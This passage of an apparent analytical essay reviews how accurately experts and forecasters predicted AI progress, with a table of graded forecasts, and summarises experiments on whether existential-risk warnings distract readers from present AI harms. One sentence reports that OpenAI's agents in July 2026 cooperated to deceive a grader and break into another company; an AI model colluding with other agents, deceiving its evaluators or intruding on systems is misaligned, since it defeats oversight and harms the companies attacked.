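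The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Shane Legg, his co-founder at Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Legg's forecast is easier to meet because it requires only a minimal form of AGI.

These four opinions reached the news partly because they were striking. Hubinger, Hassabis and Legg have better information than most of the panel because they can see unreleased models, but they also work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful. Published estimates of this kind range from almost zero to 99.9 percent, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for anything from extinction to a permanent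 loss of human control. Averaging the estimates would therefore produce a meaningless number.

### How accurate forecasters have been

The longest test so far began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 25 percent, and the superforecasters 10 percent. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology.

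Later forecasts made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after its survey closed, a new model reached the score on a coding benchmark that the panel had forecast for 2030. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted benchmark results fairly well but underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

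The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile public predictions, and only one of the first five to reach their deadline came true. Five is a very small sample, and high-profile predictions are more likely to be extreme, but two of the failed predictions were made by writers of the nine accounts.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
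| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (tournament) | 9% chance from experts, 2% from superforecasters | It happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard coding test (panel) | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (panel) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Not yet settled, but nearly reached with over seven months left |
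| Cybench, a hacking test (newsletter readers) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (newsletter readers) | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (newsletter readers) | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem (newsletter readers) | 2% by the end of 2025 | 0.6% | Too fast |
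| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 (Amodei) | Yes | No | Too fast |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Altman) | Yes | No, in the Ledger's judgement | Too fast |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk) | Yes | No | Too fast |

AI 2027 also predicted somewhat faster progress on coding benchmarks than occurred. Company leaders seem to predict real changes a year or more too early. For example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, though later than they predicted. Expert panels have expected models to gain abilities later than they did, sometimes by many years. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it has already solved such a problem. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI a chance of about 30 percent or less of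 solving a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, while another quarter said 81 percent or more, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

A reader should therefore move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but nobody knows by how much, because the panel's errors were about test results, while its definition of AGI requires a system good enough and cheap enough to do nearly every office job. The newsletter readers' forecasts show that people can predict benchmark results correctly and still misjudge their consequences. In the tournament, a simple formula that extended the existing trend did at least as well as individual forecasters.

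We can't use short-run forecasting accuracy to decide whose warnings to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025.

Forecasts about governments are harder to grade. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

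### What warnings do to readers

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues strongly that after 60 years there had been no recursive self-improvement and no strategic misalignment, while job losses and concentrated power were real. The first half of that argument is now much weaker, since OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to deceive a grader and break into another company. But talk of extinction could still distract people from present harms even if the danger is real.

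Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and one also included Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risk, present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's ability to cause each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be, and in the third, they rated ability, likelihood and seriousness.

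The headlines about extinction made people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall in any consistent way:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
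| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. People in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

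This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a long book or a month of news coverage, because the participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. Long warnings may also reach a different audience, since people who choose to spend an evening on the subject are often worried already. Before a public event at Harvard, the median listener put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

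Campaigners may raise more concern about AI with messages about jobs, relationships or mental health than with messages about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, after testing messages on 1,063 people. Extinction is hard to relate to one's own life, and people avoid thinking about death. The team works for advocacy and communications groups, so it has experience with such messages but also an interest in promoting a better one.

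None of these experiments tested officials, and the results may not apply to them. A voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, so time spent on superintelligence leaves less for issues such as biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

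The evidence on institutions is thin and mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the claim that talk of extinction has diverted political leaders from immediate concerns, and finds that attention to those concerns has held steady or grown alongside it. But overall attention to AI was rising fast in those years, so attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The claim gets some support from the International AI Safety Report, which narrowed its scope in 2026 and dropped present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, although the UN panel can still study some of them.

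Vance is the only senior official who has described his reaction to one of the accounts, AI 2027, at any length. Like most of Hoes and Gilardi's participants, he still worried more about present harms after reading a warning, but one interview is not enough to show whether AI 2027 changed his priorities.
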